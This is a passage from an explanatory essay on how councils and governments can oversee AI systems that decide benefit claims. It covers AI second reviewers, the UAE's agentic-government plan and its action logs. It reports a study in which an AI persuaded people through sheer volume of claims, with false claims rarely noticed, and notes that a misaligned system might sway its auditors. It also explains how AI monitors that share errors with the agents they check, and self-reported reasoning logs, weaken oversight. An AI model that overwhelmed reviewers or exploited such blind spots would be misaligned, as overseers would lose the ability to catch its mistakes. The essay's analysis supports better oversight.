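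An agency could use the list to excuse poor review. If reviewers miss most errors, the council could say that they were really there for the claimant's dignity. The council should therefore have to name the reviewers' roles before it starts using the system, and test each one. This fits Green's proposal, since an agency can't produce evidence that oversight works without first saying what it should achieve.

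### Using a second AI to help the reviewer

A person cannot read 100,000 claims closely, but a second AI system can go through all of them and flag some for a person to check. Suppose the first system decides 1,000 of the claims wrongly. A second system with different weaknesses flags 900 of those errors, along with 990 correct decisions. Because nearly half of the flagged decisions are wrong, human review now does more good than harm. The reviewers correct 540 errors and add about 50, which leaves about 510 wrong decisions, compared with 1,000 without any review and 5,350 if the same people checked every claim.

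Shared errors take away much of this benefit. If the second system has the same blind spot as the first for half of the 1,000 errors, it flags only 450 of them, and the final number of wrong decisions is about 780. About 0.55% of the claims it passes would then be wrong, compared with about 0.1% if the two systems' mistakes were unrelated. An official who assumed they were unrelated would underestimate the risk more than fivefold. The council can reduce this problem by giving the second system the original documents instead of the first system's summary. It can measure how much of the problem remains by auditing claims that both systems passed.

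Like an explanation, the second system's output helps most when the reviewer can quickly confirm it, as with "The employer's letter on page 14 says £400 was arrears". If the output is "Nothing in the file changes the result", a busy reviewer will probably believe it without checking.

Persuasive wording could make that worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of the persuaders, and rated it again. Those who talked to an AI moved 4.6 points further towards the proposal than those who talked to a debater.

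The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

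The participants were paid survey takers giving opinions on policy, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. An official who decides a factual question with the file open might well resist persuasion better. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems among those whom a misaligned system might influence, but they did not test whether this happens. The study is still a reason not to let the second system argue with the reviewer. That system could list a few findings, each with a page reference, and offer no verdict. Short messages persuaded people less in the experiment, but that doesn't establish that they would help an official find errors.

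### Agents that take many steps

An *AI agent* pursues a goal through a series of actions and chooses at least some of them itself. At Mrs Hale's council, an agent might collect the documents, question the employer, calculate the income, send the refusal and stop an existing payment. If it takes 12 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 11% of claims will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are unrelated and no later step corrects them. A reviewer who sees only the last steps may find them consistent, because they build on the mistake.

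Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that review at the end comes too late because designers have already decided what the system should optimise and how to weigh competing aims. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible result while leaving those choices unexamined. He wants political authorisation and limits set in advance, including on a system's objectives, its data and when it may act alone.

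This argument is persuasive for a system that allocates road repairs across a city, where each decision may look fine on its own, but less persuasive for individual claims. Santoro lists Allegheny County's child welfare tool among systems that function as delegated authority, yet call workers rejected many of its mistaken labels. With only limits set in advance, no one would have found Mrs Hale's letter. An agent needs both kinds of control, and a person should check before any step that is hard to undo, such as stopping a payment.

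In April 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The announcement also describes AI as a partner to "support decisions". The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) gives the deadline as 2028 and refers to "authorised tasks", with human support when needed.

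In an opinion piece, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless and say that AI is supposed to decide and execute "without human intervention". Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* does quote the prime minister as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". But the official English text uses "without human intervention" to describe what AI models can do today, not to set a rule that officials must stay out. The critics' concern about incentives has stronger support, because the announcement says that the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they implement the new standards.

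It is unclear from the 50% target how many decisions will pass to machines. The first four federal agents cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes several of them as helping staff. In WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), Dubai's electricity and water authority says it has made 16 of its 21 services autonomous, but 13 of the 16 rely on one framework for reconciling payments.

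In October the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, described limits that the April announcement had not mentioned. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he said about 30% of services are too risky for the government to consider automating, and that a decision affecting somebody's livelihood is a "red line". He also said the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both AI systems and people audit these logs.

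Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also object that nobody can trace a mistake through a long chain of automated steps. The logs partly meet this objection, but people could read only a small share of them. If the council's agent took 12 steps on each of 100,000 claims, reading every entry for 30 seconds would take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for seven full-time staff. AI would have to do most of the auditing, and it might make the same errors as the agents. An agent's record of its own reasoning is also not independent evidence that it read the documents correctly.

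The red line may be difficult to apply to whole services. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that the minister gave passport renewal as a suitable low-risk task. Renewing a passport on time harms nobody, but wrongly refusing to renew one could make someone lose their job. The same is true of trade licences, which the emirate of Ajman has begun to renew with an agent. A government could let agents complete renewals but require them to hand the case to an official before any refusal.

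According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), the agent should also explain the steps and get the customer's approval before it acts, and the customer should be able to object or make corrections. This check is useful because the applicant often has evidence that the system missed. If the council had shown Mrs Hale the figure of £1,750 before refusing her claim, she could have pointed to her employer's letter in a minute. This wouldn't protect people who can't follow the explanation, and few claimants would report a mistake in their own favour, so the council would still need its own checks for both cases.
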